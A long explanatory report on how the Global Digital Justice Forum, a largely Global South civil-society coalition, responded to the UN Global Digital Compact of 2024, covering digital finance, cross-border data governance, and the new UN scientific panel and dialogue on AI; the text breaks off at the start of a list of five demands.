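# The Global Digital Justice Forum's response to the Global Digital Compact adopted in September 2024

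## The forum, the compact and the forum's overall verdict

The Global Digital Compact (the compact) is an agreement among UN member states on digital cooperation and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Governments adopted it in New York on 22 September 2024, at the Summit of the Future, as an annex to a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future. The Global Digital Justice Forum (the forum) is a coalition of civil society groups, mostly from the Global South, that lobbied over the compact's contents from early 2023. Its members seek what they call digital justice, which means that countries and peoples share fairly in the benefits of digital technology and in control over it. This aim includes internet access and privacy but is broader than both.

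### The coalition and its secretariat

In April 2023 the forum sent the UN its first full set of demands, *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact*, and named fifteen member organisations. They included Oxfam International, Public Services International (a federation of public-sector trade unions), the feminist network Development Alternatives with Women for a New Era, and Third World Network. Few of the fifteen focus mainly on the internet. Many came to digital policy through trade, labour, the environment or development, and the forum's positions reflect this background. Its members regard the digital divide as "fundamentally a development divide", which better connections alone will not close.

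The forum had grown to 34 members by February 2025, when it issued *The GDJF Johannesburg Communiqué*, a statement against the ties between American technology companies and the US government. Later that year it published a joint statement with another coalition on the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), the UN summit of 2003 and 2005 whose agreements framed UN digital policy. The membership lists attached to that statement show 44 organisations and 16 individuals in the forum. All fifteen of the 2023 members were still there, alongside specialist digital rights groups such as Derechos Digitales in Latin America and Research ICT Africa. Six of the 44 organisations also belonged to the other coalition, the Global Digital Rights Coalition for WSIS, which promotes multistakeholder governance, in which companies, civil society and technical experts take part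 in rule-making or discussion alongside governments. The forum was wary of one version of that model in 2023, so its early positions may not reflect the views of every group now on its list.

IT for Change, a not-for-profit based in Bengaluru, India, acts as the forum's secretariat. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's profile *IT for Change* describes it as combining research, field practice and policy work. The organisation also does much of the forum's public speaking. Its page *Global Digital Justice Forum* lists some twenty interventions and events between early 2023 and August 2024, and every speaker named there represented IT for Change.

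### From a UN report to an adopted text

The compact goes back to 2020, when member states marked the UN's seventy-fifth anniversary by asking the Secretary-General, António Guterres, for proposals on common challenges. Guterres replied in September 2021 with a report, *Our Common Agenda*. According to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* page, he suggested in the report that the UN, governments, companies and civil society prepare a digital compact together, for agreement at a Summit of the Future. He issued a policy brief on the compact in May 2023. Sweden and Zambia, which led the negotiations, released the first full text, the zero draft, in April 2024, and diplomats revised it repeatedly from May to September.

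The adopted text has five objectives:

1. close all digital divides and speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030;
2. widen inclusion in the digital economy and the benefits people draw from it;
3. foster an inclusive, open, safe and secure digital space that respects human rights;
4. advance responsible, equitable and interoperable data governance, which means making countries' rules on data compatible so that data can cross borders;
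5. strengthen the international governance of AI for the benefit of humanity.

The compact is not legally binding. It is an annex to General Assembly resolution 79/1, which is a political commitment rather than a treaty. *Recommendations on the implementation of the Global Digital Compact*, from the World Association for Christian Communication (WACC), a member of the forum, also calls it a "non-binding international agreement".

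The compact therefore matters mostly for the work it starts. Governments agreed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the AI panel) to assess AI's risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the AI dialogue), a UN meeting of governments and other stakeholders. They also asked the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) to set up a group on data governance (the data working group), with a report due at the General Assembly session that opened in September 2026. Little of this was ready when the compact was adopted. The General Assembly settled the terms for the panel and the dialogue eleven months later, on 26 August 2025, in its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). Funding was also left for later, and the UN Secretariat told delegates at the summit that Guterres would present the resource needs of the whole Pact from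 2025 onwards. Member states are to review the compact for the first time in 2027.

More than ten states objected to drafts of the compact under the silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless someone objects before a deadline. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*, cross-border data flows and the military use of technology were among the points on which states clashed. As the summit opened, Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact stating that the UN must not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. Its co-sponsors included Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria. The Republic of the Congo moved to take no action on the amendment, and its motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes by consensus.

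Accounts of the vote differ slightly, though not on the result. Mwangi, Bullon-Cassis and Davenport (2024), in *Summit of the Future Highlights*, give the same numbers as a vote on the amendment itself, while the United Nations (2024) reported that the Assembly decided not to act on the proposal, which fits the foundation's version. China abstained on the Congolese motion and welcomed the compact the next day. Guterres spoke of the first "truly universal agreement" on the governance and risks of AI. But consensus at the UN means only that no state forced a vote on the text, and several governments that let it through were unhappy with it.

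### What the forum had asked for

The forum's submission of April 2023 is the best baseline for judging what it gained and lost, because its members wrote it before there was a draft to react to. They called the compact an important milestone, but said the opportunity would be realized only if governments rejected the "equal footing" model, in which companies take part in policymaking on the same terms as states, and built a new democratic framework founded on human rights. The forum arranged its demands under eight themes. Seven matched those in Guterres's 2021 report, and the forum added the eighth, on feminism.

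| Theme | Chief demands, April 2023 |
|---|---|
| Connecting people and schools | A compulsory tax on dominant digital companies, paid into a fund for public digital infrastructure in developing countries |
| Internet fragmentation | Freedom from US jurisdiction for ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names; binding international technology standards |
| Data protection | A binding global framework, with some areas of life closed to the data market and a right to encryption |
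| Human rights online | A new class of data rights, including rights to explanation and to a say in decisions about data innovations; recognition of peoples' sovereign right to govern their data |
| Discrimination and misleading content | Legal immunity for platforms only if their moderation and recommendation systems meet human rights obligations |
| AI | Binding rules on autonomous weapons; a ban on non-human control of nuclear launches; public finance for AI in developing countries |
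| Digital commons | A mechanism for sharing the benefits of global data resources, akin to the Nagoya Protocol on genetic resources |
| Feminist approach | International tax reform so that states in the Global South can pay for public care services |

The word "binding" recurs throughout the forum's submission, so a non-binding compact was always going to disappoint it, whatever the wording. The compact is better judged by which of the forum's subjects governments took up, and whether they gave anyone a mandate to continue work on them, than by how many demands it met. It covers finance, data and AI in some form, but does not include the forum's tax or its binding rules on data rights.

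The forum continued to press its views while the compact was being negotiated. In March 2024 it commented on the proposed structure, and in April it suggested changes to the zero draft, including a reference to the right of peoples to self-determination. Merrin Muhammed Ashraf of IT for Change delivered the forum's statement on Rev 3, the third revised draft, at an online consultation on 22 August 2024. Also in August, a month before the compact was adopted, the forum wrote a rejoinder to an open letter in which technologists warned that the draft might centralise internet governance.

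### Whose response it is

The forum appears to have issued no formal statement on the adopted text. The fullest response from its side is an article, *The Global Digital Compact is Here: What Now for Civil Society?*, which Bot Populi, an online magazine on technology and social justice, dates 14 October 2024. The Association for Progressive Communications, a network of digital rights groups, listed the article on 16 October and named Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami of IT for Change as its authors.

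Gurumurthy and Chami both hold senior posts at the secretariat, so they are well placed to know the forum's views. Gurumurthy was its executive director when she spoke about carrying out the compact at an online roundtable on 31 October 2024, described in IT for Change's *What's next for the Global Digital Compact?* The programme for the Internet Governance Forum's *A Global Compact for Digital Justice* (2023), a session on southern perspectives, lists Chami as deputy director and Gurumurthy under both IT for Change and the Global Digital Justice Forum. The Global Digital Justice Forum has also given Gurumurthy's address for queries about its submissions.

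Even so, the views in the article belong to Gurumurthy and Chami. They write as part of civil society at large and do not mention the forum, and no member organisation signed the text. IT for Change puts the forum's name at the top of other items on its website, but not this one. The absence of a forum statement from the secretariat's list of outputs is weaker evidence, because the list stops in August 2024 and omits statements that the forum certainly made later. Where Gurumurthy and Chami repeat a demand from the April 2023 submission, such as the tax on digital companies, it is reasonable to treat the position as the forum's too.

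The forum returned to the compact under its own name in October 2025, when it sent the UN detailed comments on the first draft of the WSIS review, *Zero draft of the WSIS+20 Outcome Document* (2025), and cited the compact as an authority for its own amendments. It drew on paragraph 6, where governments promise to work with other stakeholders "within their respective roles and responsibilities", which suits its objection to equal footing. It quoted paragraph 8(f), on "tackling existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power", to support a sentence on market power, and used paragraph 10, on technology transfer, to argue for public financing of digital infrastructure. The forum also wanted the CSTD to discuss the compact's work on data and AI as a standing annual item.

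These citations show which sentences the forum thought useful a year after the compact's adoption, but they do not amount to approval, because a lobbying group quotes whatever helps it. The forum's other formal texts of the period focus on other subjects. *GDJF's Call to Action for WSIS+20 and Beyond* sets out an agenda for the 2025 review and for other UN processes. In *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the forum's members say what they would count as success at the first AI dialogue.

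### A flawed text worth using

Gurumurthy and Chami call the compact a product of "the wrestle for ideas against the backdrop of war and want". Their first complaint is that a text this broad and ambitious needed much longer deliberation. They argue that the arrival of generative AI could even have justified a third phase of WSIS, with plenaries and issue caucuses open to wide participation by civil society. But they also concede that governments cannot wait too long to respond to technology when the lack of rules does harm every day. The two points are in tension, and Gurumurthy and Chami do not say how much delay they would have accepted.

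The forum finds two main shortfalls in the compact. It could have included better human rights safeguards for the most marginalised people, and a bold new approach to data governance that took seriously Guterres's own language of a common future. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation with little sympathy for the forum's economics, also found that the wording on human rights had grown vaguer between the zero draft and the final text. The forum calls the attempt to begin work on international data principles "laudable" but objects to the way governments framed it.

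Gurumurthy and Chami write that the compact, "with all its imperfections, is here", and that one task for civil society is now a coordinated strategy to follow through on its mandate. This position is milder and narrower than the condition the forum set in April 2023. They do not return to ICANN, autonomous weapons, the moderation of online content or the feminist programme, and concentrate on three agendas: development finance for digital infrastructure in the Global South, founding principles for an international framework on data governance, and human rights as the centrepiece of AI governance. On data, civil society can try to influence the new group at the CSTD, and on AI, the panel and the dialogue. The compact creates no new body for finance, and on that agenda they direct activists first to the separate UN process on financing for development.

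## Public finance and control over data

### Who pays for digital infrastructure

In their October 2024 article for Bot Populi, Gurumurthy and Chami credit governments with defining digital infrastructure broadly. The compact covers internet connections, data standards, open training data, computing power for AI, and digital public infrastructure, which means shared systems, such as digital identity or payments, that other services can build on. Gurumurthy and Chami see this breadth as a gain because governments linked all of it to the 2030 development goals. Once governments accept that poor countries need computing power as well as a phone signal, it is harder to treat either as a purely commercial matter.

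Gurumurthy and Chami object to the compact's reliance on private investment and on blended finance, in which public or charitable money takes on some of the risk to draw private investors in. They write that this approach has been the norm since the UN's 2015 conference on financing for development in Addis Ababa, and that it has made the debt crisis worse. Private investors lend to developing countries on far less favourable terms, and the projects then earn too little to cover the cost of the finance. They argue that private funding of digital projects also strengthens the large technology companies and their hold on data.

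Gurumurthy and Chami give no figures for the claim about loans. The claim is plausible, because a network for poor customers earns little and a commercial lender still wants a commercial return. In a 2025 appeal, *No digital justice without fiscal justice*, the Global Digital Justice Forum put global public debt at $100 trillion and reported that 25 out of 54 countries spend more on interest than on health and food security. These figures describe debt in general and do not show how much of it came from blended finance, let alone from digital projects. Private investment also does not always add to public debt. If a phone company builds masts with its shareholders' money, the state owes nothing unless it has guaranteed the company's loans or income.

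The evidence on whether markets bring people online is better. In September 2024, Bot Populi published a longer critique addressed to the diplomats negotiating Rev 4, and Gurumurthy and Chami reuse several of its passages. The critique cites 2023 research by the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, which found that 5% of the world's people had no mobile broadband coverage, while 38% were covered but did not use it. More than half the countries of sub-Saharan Africa had missed a UN target of keeping the price of one gigabyte of data below 2% of average monthly income.

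These figures only partly support each side. Commercial operators have built most of the networks that now reach 95% of people, which counts in favour of the market. But cost keeps many people offline, and new masts alone will not fix that. The figures therefore support public spending on cheaper data and phones more than on infrastructure. The September article adds that the number of Africans within range of a network but not using it rose between 2014 and 2020. That can happen even while access improves. If a network reaches 100 more people and 40 of them sign up, the number of covered non-users rises by 60.

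The same article has one detailed case of a large company's power to damage smaller rivals, even with a weaker product. Meta released a translation model for 200 languages, 54 of them African. The model had many faults in Amharic, Tigrinya and two dialects of Twi, where the local organisations Ghana NLP and Lesan did better, yet its release drove investment away from local businesses. The case concerns venture capital, though, so it offers little evidence about the blended finance that the compact promotes.

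### Aid, taxes and the AI fund

Gurumurthy and Chami want public money instead of private finance. In 2023 the main donor governments gave 0.37% of their gross national income as official development assistance, against the UN target of 0.7%. The Bot Populi article calls for that target to become a minimum and for donors to earmark aid for non-market ways of building digital infrastructure. It also proposes two taxes. A digital development tax, suggested by Guterres, would require multinational platform companies to help pay for connecting people who are still offline. The other, proposed by civil society groups, is a global tax on financial transactions. The UN cannot tax anyone, so these proposals depend on the same governments that chose private finance in the compact.

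In the adopted compact, governments called for larger allocations to digital and data projects within development aid, according to an April 2025 policy brief from the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries. They also named multilateral development banks and a UN fund for the development goals as sources of finance. But they set no amount and adopted neither tax, so the main criticism of Rev 4 still holds. Bot Populi's September article made the narrower complaint that the draft left developing countries to import foreign AI models and adapt them with local data. That complaint does not hold for the adopted compact, which promises wider access to open training data and computing power, and help with training and developing models.

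For AI, governments asked Secretary-General Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options" that take account of a Global Fund on AI, which his advisory body had recommended. The forum had wanted mandatory financing. Two years later, Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, still called the fund "proposed" and put its size at three billion dollars. It is unclear whether any government has pledged money to it.

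The UN's financing for development process, where Gurumurthy and Chami had told activists to go first, also disappointed the forum. In its 2025 appeal the Global Digital Justice Forum wrote that negotiators at the fourth conference in that process had significantly weakened the language on debt, tax and development finance. It turned to the WSIS review with six demands:

1. a digital development tax along the lines Guterres proposed;
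2. stronger international action on tax evasion, money laundering and illicit flows in online business;
3. a UN tax convention that makes no exceptions for the digital economy;
4. trade rules that leave countries free to tax cross-border digital services;
5. an end to national taxes on social media and mobile money, with taxes on corporations to replace the revenue;
6. public reports from corporations, country by country, on their taxes, activity and employees.

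Only the first of these would create a new levy for connectivity. The others concern states' general power to tax digital business, which the forum thought mattered more, probably because of the revenue at stake. It estimates that developing countries lost $56 billion in potential tariff revenue between 2017 and 2020, which it blames on restrictions in trade deals and the World Trade Organization's moratorium on customs duties for electronic transmissions. That is $14 billion a year, more than four times the proposed AI fund. Governments would have collected this money only if they had imposed the duties and customers had kept buying at the higher prices.

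### Compatible formats and compatible laws

Gurumurthy and Chami welcomed the data working group because it could consider the economic value of data alongside other interests in data. The group's mandate also includes how to share the benefits of data. They objected to the word "interoperable" in the compact's fourth objective. The United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), dated 11 July, already has that objective in its final form, well before the compact was adopted in September.

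In Bot Populi, Gurumurthy and Chami criticize governments for applying "interoperability", an engineering term, to politics. Two hospitals in different countries have interoperable data if both record blood tests in the same format, so that each one's computers can read the other's files. Even when the formats match, the law determines whether a file may cross the border, what the recipient may do with it and whom the patient can sue. They hold that each country must choose its own data laws to suit its politics, culture and economy.

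The wording of paragraph 48 supports them to some extent. According to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*, governments commit in that paragraph to interoperability between "data policy frameworks", which are sets of rules. They then invite the working group to propose ways to support interoperability between "data systems", which could mean little more than databases. The paragraph does not explain how the two relate.

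Bot Populi's September article uses genetic sequences to illustrate the danger. Under the Nagoya Protocol, a country can control access to its plants, animals and microbes, and has a right to a fair share of what others gain from them. But once a scientist has sequenced a plant's DNA, a company may no longer need the plant. The sequence goes into the International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration, a network of global databases with free, unrestricted and even anonymous access. A drug company can use the sequence to develop a product, then patent that product. The country of origin may never learn who used the sequence, and so has little chance of claiming a share.

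The article adapted this case from Third World Network, one of the forum's members. The case shows how shared formats can spread data beyond the reach of the law, because the databases exchange files easily but have no common rule on benefits. It does not show that countries should avoid compatible laws. A rule that attached the country's claim to the sequence wherever it went would protect the country better than a national law that stops at the border, and such a rule would itself be a form of interoperable governance. The forum proposed something similar in 2023, a mechanism like the Nagoya Protocol for data.

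The Forum's economic argument is stronger. Developing countries export raw data and buy back digital products, often at high prices, so easier cross-border data flows help them little until they can process data themselves. The September article also warns that a common benchmark for privacy could fall to the lowest standard everyone will accept and leave out other rights in data.

The negotiators did not accept these arguments. The adopted compact keeps the wording that the article singled out in paragraph 46 of Rev 4, on mechanisms "to enable data to flow with trust within and between countries". The article had called for governments to recognise each state's "strategic autonomy" over cross-border data, but the adopted paragraph mentions only respect for privacy safeguards and "applicable legal frameworks".

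### The case for trusted data flows

On the day the compact was adopted, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), a technology trade association, welcomed the promised dialogue on trusted cross-border data flows. Its president, Matt Schruers, said the compact recognised the ability to move data across the internet as critical to international trade and the digital economy.

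Governments and companies have since made the case in more detail to the working group. *Why a cross-track approach is necessary to steer the work* (Gurumurthy, 2026) summarises their submissions to argue against them. Canada supports "data free flow with trust", the open movement of data between countries with safeguards for privacy and security. In trade agreements, it seeks binding bans on restricting data flows and on requiring companies to store data in the country, with exceptions for legitimate public policy and national security. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) calls the choice between data flows and national control a "false dichotomy". It argues that countries can recognise each other's laws as adequate without making them identical, so that companies don't have to comply twice. Carl Gahnberg of the Internet Society objects on technical grounds that forced local storage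 makes the internet less efficient, less secure and less open.

The ICC has a good answer to the charge that interoperability means one law for everybody, since mutual recognition lets countries keep different laws. Its answer on economics is weaker, because a country with excellent privacy law can still earn nothing from its data. Canada's trade clauses would also stop a developing country from requiring local data storage, which it might want to do while it builds its own industry. Canada acknowledges that large companies may benefit from compatible rules before small ones do.

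By January 2026 Gurumurthy had developed an alternative, "data flows with data rights". Data would cross borders for particular purposes and under conditions, communities as well as individuals would have rights in it, and trade negotiations would no longer cover it. The submission accepts common technical standards as a useful tool, for instance to stop platforms from locking in their users, but not as a goal. It cites the African Union's data policy framework, which supports interoperability across the continent while respecting national control of data. This position is more workable than that of the 2024 articles because it allows for common rules among countries with similar interests.

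### What the data working group has done

The compact did not specify who would sit on the working group. In March 2025, the CSTD's bureau decided on 27 states and 27 non-state members. According to UNCTAD's *Working group on data governance at all levels*, the non-state seats went to eight people from business, eight from civil society, seven academics and four from technical bodies. Gurumurthy has a civil society seat, so the forum's secretariat is represented in the group it had hoped to influence. Microsoft, Alibaba and the ICC also have seats, and the states include the US, China, India and Brazil.

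Members disagreed about the group's purpose from the first meeting, in May 2025. CSTD's *Chair's Summary* (2025) reports that the US delegation argued that states should govern data nationally, and that the group should share information and build skills instead of writing universal principles. The US also refused any reaffirmation of the Sustainable Development Goals. Canada, Switzerland, Indonesia, Brazil and others wanted to keep the compact's language on development and equity. Gurumurthy and the Gambia asked for explicit references to data stewardship, sovereignty and remedies for unequal power. The US and Gurumurthy therefore both appealed to sovereignty, but Gurumurthy wanted the UN to set principles that protect weaker states, while the US wanted to keep it from setting principles.

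In July the members avoided the dispute by defining the mandate only as paragraph 48 of the compact in CSTD's *Terms of Reference* (2025), so neither the US nor Gurumurthy could rewrite it. The draft that the CSTD (2025) had prepared in March promised a report on fundamental principles, with "detailed proposals" for interoperability and benefit-sharing, but the adopted terms require only a report on progress. The US had wanted even summaries of disagreement to require consensus. According to Digital Watch, the members agreed instead that the chair would add a note wherever they could not agree, without presenting any view as that of the majority or the minority.

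The group then divided its work into four tracks, on principles, interoperability, benefit-sharing and data flows. Interoperability remained a heading, although Gurumurthy and Chami had wanted "data justice" to frame the whole discussion. The secretariat's first summary for that track, drawn from 31 contributions, reflected some of their concerns. It covered legal and cultural questions as well as technical ones, warned that interoperability could lower data protection standards and reinforce market concentration, and identified ways of cooperating without full harmonisation.

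The working group progressed more slowly than planned. The March 2025 draft allowed for at most five meetings, ending by April 2026. The first chair, Péter Major of Hungary, died in 2025, and the CSTD's bureau chose the Brazilian ambassador Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota as interim chair. The zero draft of the report came up for discussion only in June 2026, at the session that UNCTAD's *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* announced. UNCTAD's *7th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* and *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* announce two more meetings to prepare the report, on 8–9 September and 4–5 November.

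On that timetable, the report could not be ready when the General Assembly session opened in September. The group may still meet its deadline, because the compact asks for a report "by no later than the eighty-first session". That session runs until September 2027. Members had already asked in 2025 whether they could report later in the session, after the CSTD's 2027 meeting.

The group's recommendations are therefore still open. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, to which the group's non-state vice-chair Claire Melamed belongs, quotes the zero draft's statement that AI systems depend on the quality, provenance, transparency and accountability of data. Neither side in the argument over data flows would object to that. The partnership's own advice is closer to the forum's. It recommends that countries cooperate on technical interoperability but keep their regulatory autonomy,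 because uniform rules for data flows could deepen inequality.

The CSTD has meanwhile taken up its own priority theme, "Data Governance for Development: From Asymmetry to Equitable Stewardship". UNCTAD's *Non-Official Documents* include contributions on the theme from Brazil and Burkina Faso, dated August 2026. The theme's title contains much of the vocabulary that Gurumurthy and the Gambia had failed to get into the working group's terms of reference, though it does not bind any government.

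## The AI panel, the AI dialogue and human rights

### What governments agreed and what they put off

The compact deals with its two AI bodies in a few lines. Paragraph 56(a) places the AI panel within the UN and requires its members to come from many disciplines and a balance of regions. Under paragraph 56(b), the AI dialogue will take place alongside existing UN meetings. In paragraph 57, member states ask the President of the General Assembly to appoint two diplomats, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, to work out the remaining terms for both bodies through negotiations among governments and consultations with others.

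Paragraph 57 does not specify how much weight the consultations should carry, so negotiators could consult civil society and then ignore its views. The compact also does not explain how the panel's findings should become policy. If the panel found that a type of hiring software discriminates against women, governments could write a rule, discuss the matter at the AI dialogue or do nothing.

Gurumurthy and Chami still thought both bodies worth using, and in Bot Populi they urged civil society groups to monitor the panel and the dialogue and bring ideas of data and AI justice into both. Their main complaint was that governments had not stated unequivocally how AI governance rests on human rights. This is only partly fair, because the compact commits governments to uphold human rights law throughout the life cycle of digital technologies, a promise the forum cited in its own submission of May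 2026. But that general promise does not specify what a right to privacy or to decent work requires of an AI company.

### Rights at work and in science

Gurumurthy and Chami build on the legal scholar Julie Cohen's argument that human rights norms must account for what new technologies prevent and make possible, such as pervasive surveillance and AI-generated images or speech. They conclude that people can now enjoy some established rights only if they also have more specific ones. The right to privacy depends on data protection and encryption. The right to decent work depends on transparency and accountability in algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor and judge work. The right to science depends on a collective share in the benefits of common data and a right to scrutinise AI innovation.

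The argument about work is easier to accept. If a delivery company's software cuts a rider's shifts, the rider may have a legal right to fair treatment but can hardly prove unfairness without knowing which data the software used. A right to an explanation would give the rider the information needed to enforce the existing right.

The argument about science goes further. Article 15 of the 1966 International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights already recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. A community's claim on a company whose model learned from the community's data would be a new right, and states would have to agree to it. The US, where many of the largest AI companies are based, signed the covenant but never ratified it.

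Gurumurthy and Chami also object to a "narrow, legalistic" idea of rights that ignores economic structures. They want activists to show how international economic rules, including those on trade, contribute to digital injustice. By 2026 the forum had applied this reasoning to AI supply chains, including the people who label data and moderate content, and the places that supply minerals, energy and water.

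The article proposes campaigning for a UN Human Rights Council resolution that would set out a single digital human rights agenda. It also calls for a dedicated action line in the 2025 WSIS review. Action lines are the headings under which UN agencies carry out the WSIS agreements, so a new one would have given the subject a permanent place in their work. A Council resolution could direct the UN's human rights experts to particular problems, but it would not bind companies or states. In May 2026 the forum called for the Council and the UN treaty bodies, the committees that check whether states keep their human rights treaties, to monitor AI systems already in use. It did not repeat the call for a resolution.

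### The February 2025 proposals and the climate model

The negotiations under paragraph 57 let the forum's members try to influence the design of both bodies. In February 2025, five of them answered a UN survey on the subject: IT for Change, the Association for Progressive Communications, Global Partners Digital, Derechos Digitales and Media Monitoring Africa. IT for Change's *Global Digital Justice Forum's Submission to the UN Survey* names the whole coalition in its title but attributes the text to "some members". The five work mainly on digital rights and the media, so their answers are poor evidence of what the forum's trade unions and development groups wanted.

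They wanted the panel to study the effects of AI on human rights, society, politics and the environment, including harm to groups such as Indigenous people. It would both review research and recommend policies. To protect its independence, they proposed setting strict rules on conflicts of interest and excluding anyone with industry backing, although the panel could consult companies. Donors would have no influence over its agenda.

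The five wanted the dialogue to take place within or alongside existing processes, such as WSIS, the Internet Governance Forum and UN work on labour and human rights, and to ground its work in human rights law. They also warned that governments might use the panel and the dialogue as "superficial advisory bodies" to delay regulation, and asked for strong compliance mechanisms so that recommendations would lead to enforceable rules.

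Others wanted a panel closer to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research and leaves policy to governments. Timo Harakka, a Finnish member of parliament, argued for this in his contribution to *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact* (Hendrix, 2024). He credited the IPCC with giving policymakers a common factual basis, and hoped that the AI panel would be a credible check on both excessive optimism and visions of doom. The IPCC model is attractive because a government can accept a finding without accepting anyone's preferred remedy. If the same experts also prescribe laws, opponents of those laws have a reason to attack the science. But Harakka also wanted "policy advice" from the panel, so not all supporters of the climate model strictly separated facts from policy.

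Governments agree on the IPCC's facts partly because they take part in its work. They help choose its questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* by Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations. This involvement slows the work, and each cycle of reports takes six or seven years. A report on AI that took that long would describe systems no longer in use.

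Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to have some guidance over the panel and wanted a larger role in nominating its experts. Northern governments fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Protecting the panel from large technology companies had much wider support and was also the main concern of the forum's five members.

### The panel that governments created

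The UN General Assembly's resolution of August 2025 met some of the five members' requests, but replaced their strictest rules with disclosure.

| Request of February 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Policy recommendations as well as research | An annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", with shorter briefs on particular subjects |
| No industry-backed members | Candidates and members must disclose conflicts of interest, but may work for companies |
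| Funding that gives donors no influence | Voluntary contributions, including from companies, which the UN must make public |
| A dialogue within or alongside WSIS and similar processes | Meetings beside the AI for Good summit in 2026 and a UN science and technology forum in 2027 |
| A dialogue grounded in human rights law | Human rights as one of seven themes; human oversight "that complies with international law" as part of another |
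| Enforceable rules based on recommendations | No compliance mechanism |

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. More than 2,600 people applied, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

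The Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, but the US demanded one on the appointments in February 2026. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the US in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The panel therefore had broad political support, but not from the US, whose companies it most needs to understand.

The selection rules produced a membership far more diverse than the AI industry. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists eight members from African countries and two each from the US and China. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. But Oweke counts four members who work mainly for large American technology companies. The February 2025 proposal would have excluded them. All members have promised not to take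 instructions from any government or other source, but this is a weaker safeguard than excluding them because an employee can favour an employer without being instructed to.

The panel's listed donors include no technology companies: they are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy. Governments had less success in limiting the UN Secretariat's role. According to Oweke, member states preferred to have several UN agencies support the panel rather than the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office now coordinates the panel's secretariat, and staff from other agencies help as rapporteurs. Two of the nine rapporteurs came from the UN human rights office.

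### What the panel has found

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after three months of work, including a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report represents a "broad consensus" among the members, none of whom has to endorse every point. Governments do not approve the text, unlike the IPCC's summaries. This let the panel work quickly, but it also means no government has accepted the findings as its own.

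The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devotes a substantial part of its report to human rights. It finds that AI has expanded the capacity to monitor whole populations, and that biased systems often harm marginalised people. It cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South have had their images manipulated into sexualised deepfakes. It also finds that many systems used for decisions about people are too opaque for those people to obtain a legal remedy, which supports the forum's case for transparency in the workplace. The panel recommends human rights impact assessments throughout an AI system's life as a promising approach.

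The AI panel's list of rights affected by AI includes privacy, free expression, non-discrimination, health and development, but not the rights to decent work and to science, which Gurumurthy and Chami singled out. The panel treats labour mostly as a question of jobs and productivity, on which it considers the evidence inconclusive. It finds that environmental and economic harm from AI falls disproportionately on the Global South, but lists the effects of the AI supply chain, from mining to data labelling and waste, among the subjects that need more research. The forum can use this to argue for further study, though not as proof of everything it alleges about these supply chains.

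According to a Global Network Initiative report on an AI event, some civil society groups thought the panel's report put opportunities before risks and paid too little attention to bias and harm in particular settings. The executive summary does start with AI's abilities and uses, so the complaint about order is fair at least there. The complaint about bias is weaker, because the panel describes, for example, how machine translation into or from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, confused smallpox with syphilis and antibiotics with insecticides.

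The ban on prescriptions has also not been applied strictly. The panel calls a shift from moderating content to regulating the design of systems the "most urgent governance shift required". It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may not have good evidence of a harm until it is too late to prevent it. This supports the precautionary approach that the forum advocates, in which governments act against a serious risk before they have full proof.

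In September 2026 the panel issued its first thematic brief, on the risk of losing human control over AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It has suggested several subjects for later briefs, including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of AI rules.

### What the forum asked of the first dialogue

In its submission of 7 May 2026, the Global Digital Justice Forum said that AI companies' voluntary safety commitments had failed. It wanted the dialogue to recognise the need for binding standards of public accountability. It proposed an independent mechanism to assess high-risk systems before release and audit them afterwards. The forum also backed a call from the UN human rights office to suspend high-risk systems until safeguards exist and to prohibit uses incompatible with human rights law.

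The forum also called for "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from environmental law under which all states share a duty but richer states, or those that caused more of the harm, carry more of the burden. Applied to AI, this would oblige wealthy countries to help others build their own systems. The forum proposed a publicly funded "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, with research centres in many countries and a central hub. The analogy is limited because CERN's member states pay for shared facilities that no company sells, while a public AI network would have to keep up with companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

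The submission also suggests that civil society and other non-governmental participants have at least half the speaking time at the meeting, on a rotating basis. A civil society representative would help draft the summary, which would record disagreements as well as agreements. Groups from poorer countries would receive money to attend.

In July the forum issued a shorter and angrier statement with the Global South Alliance, a network of 26 organisations from Africa, Asia and Latin America. The two coalitions declare that "the emerging AI order lacks legitimacy" and accuse powerful companies of enjoying impunity. The text, republished by CIPESA (2026), an African digital policy organisation that belongs to the alliance, makes five demands:

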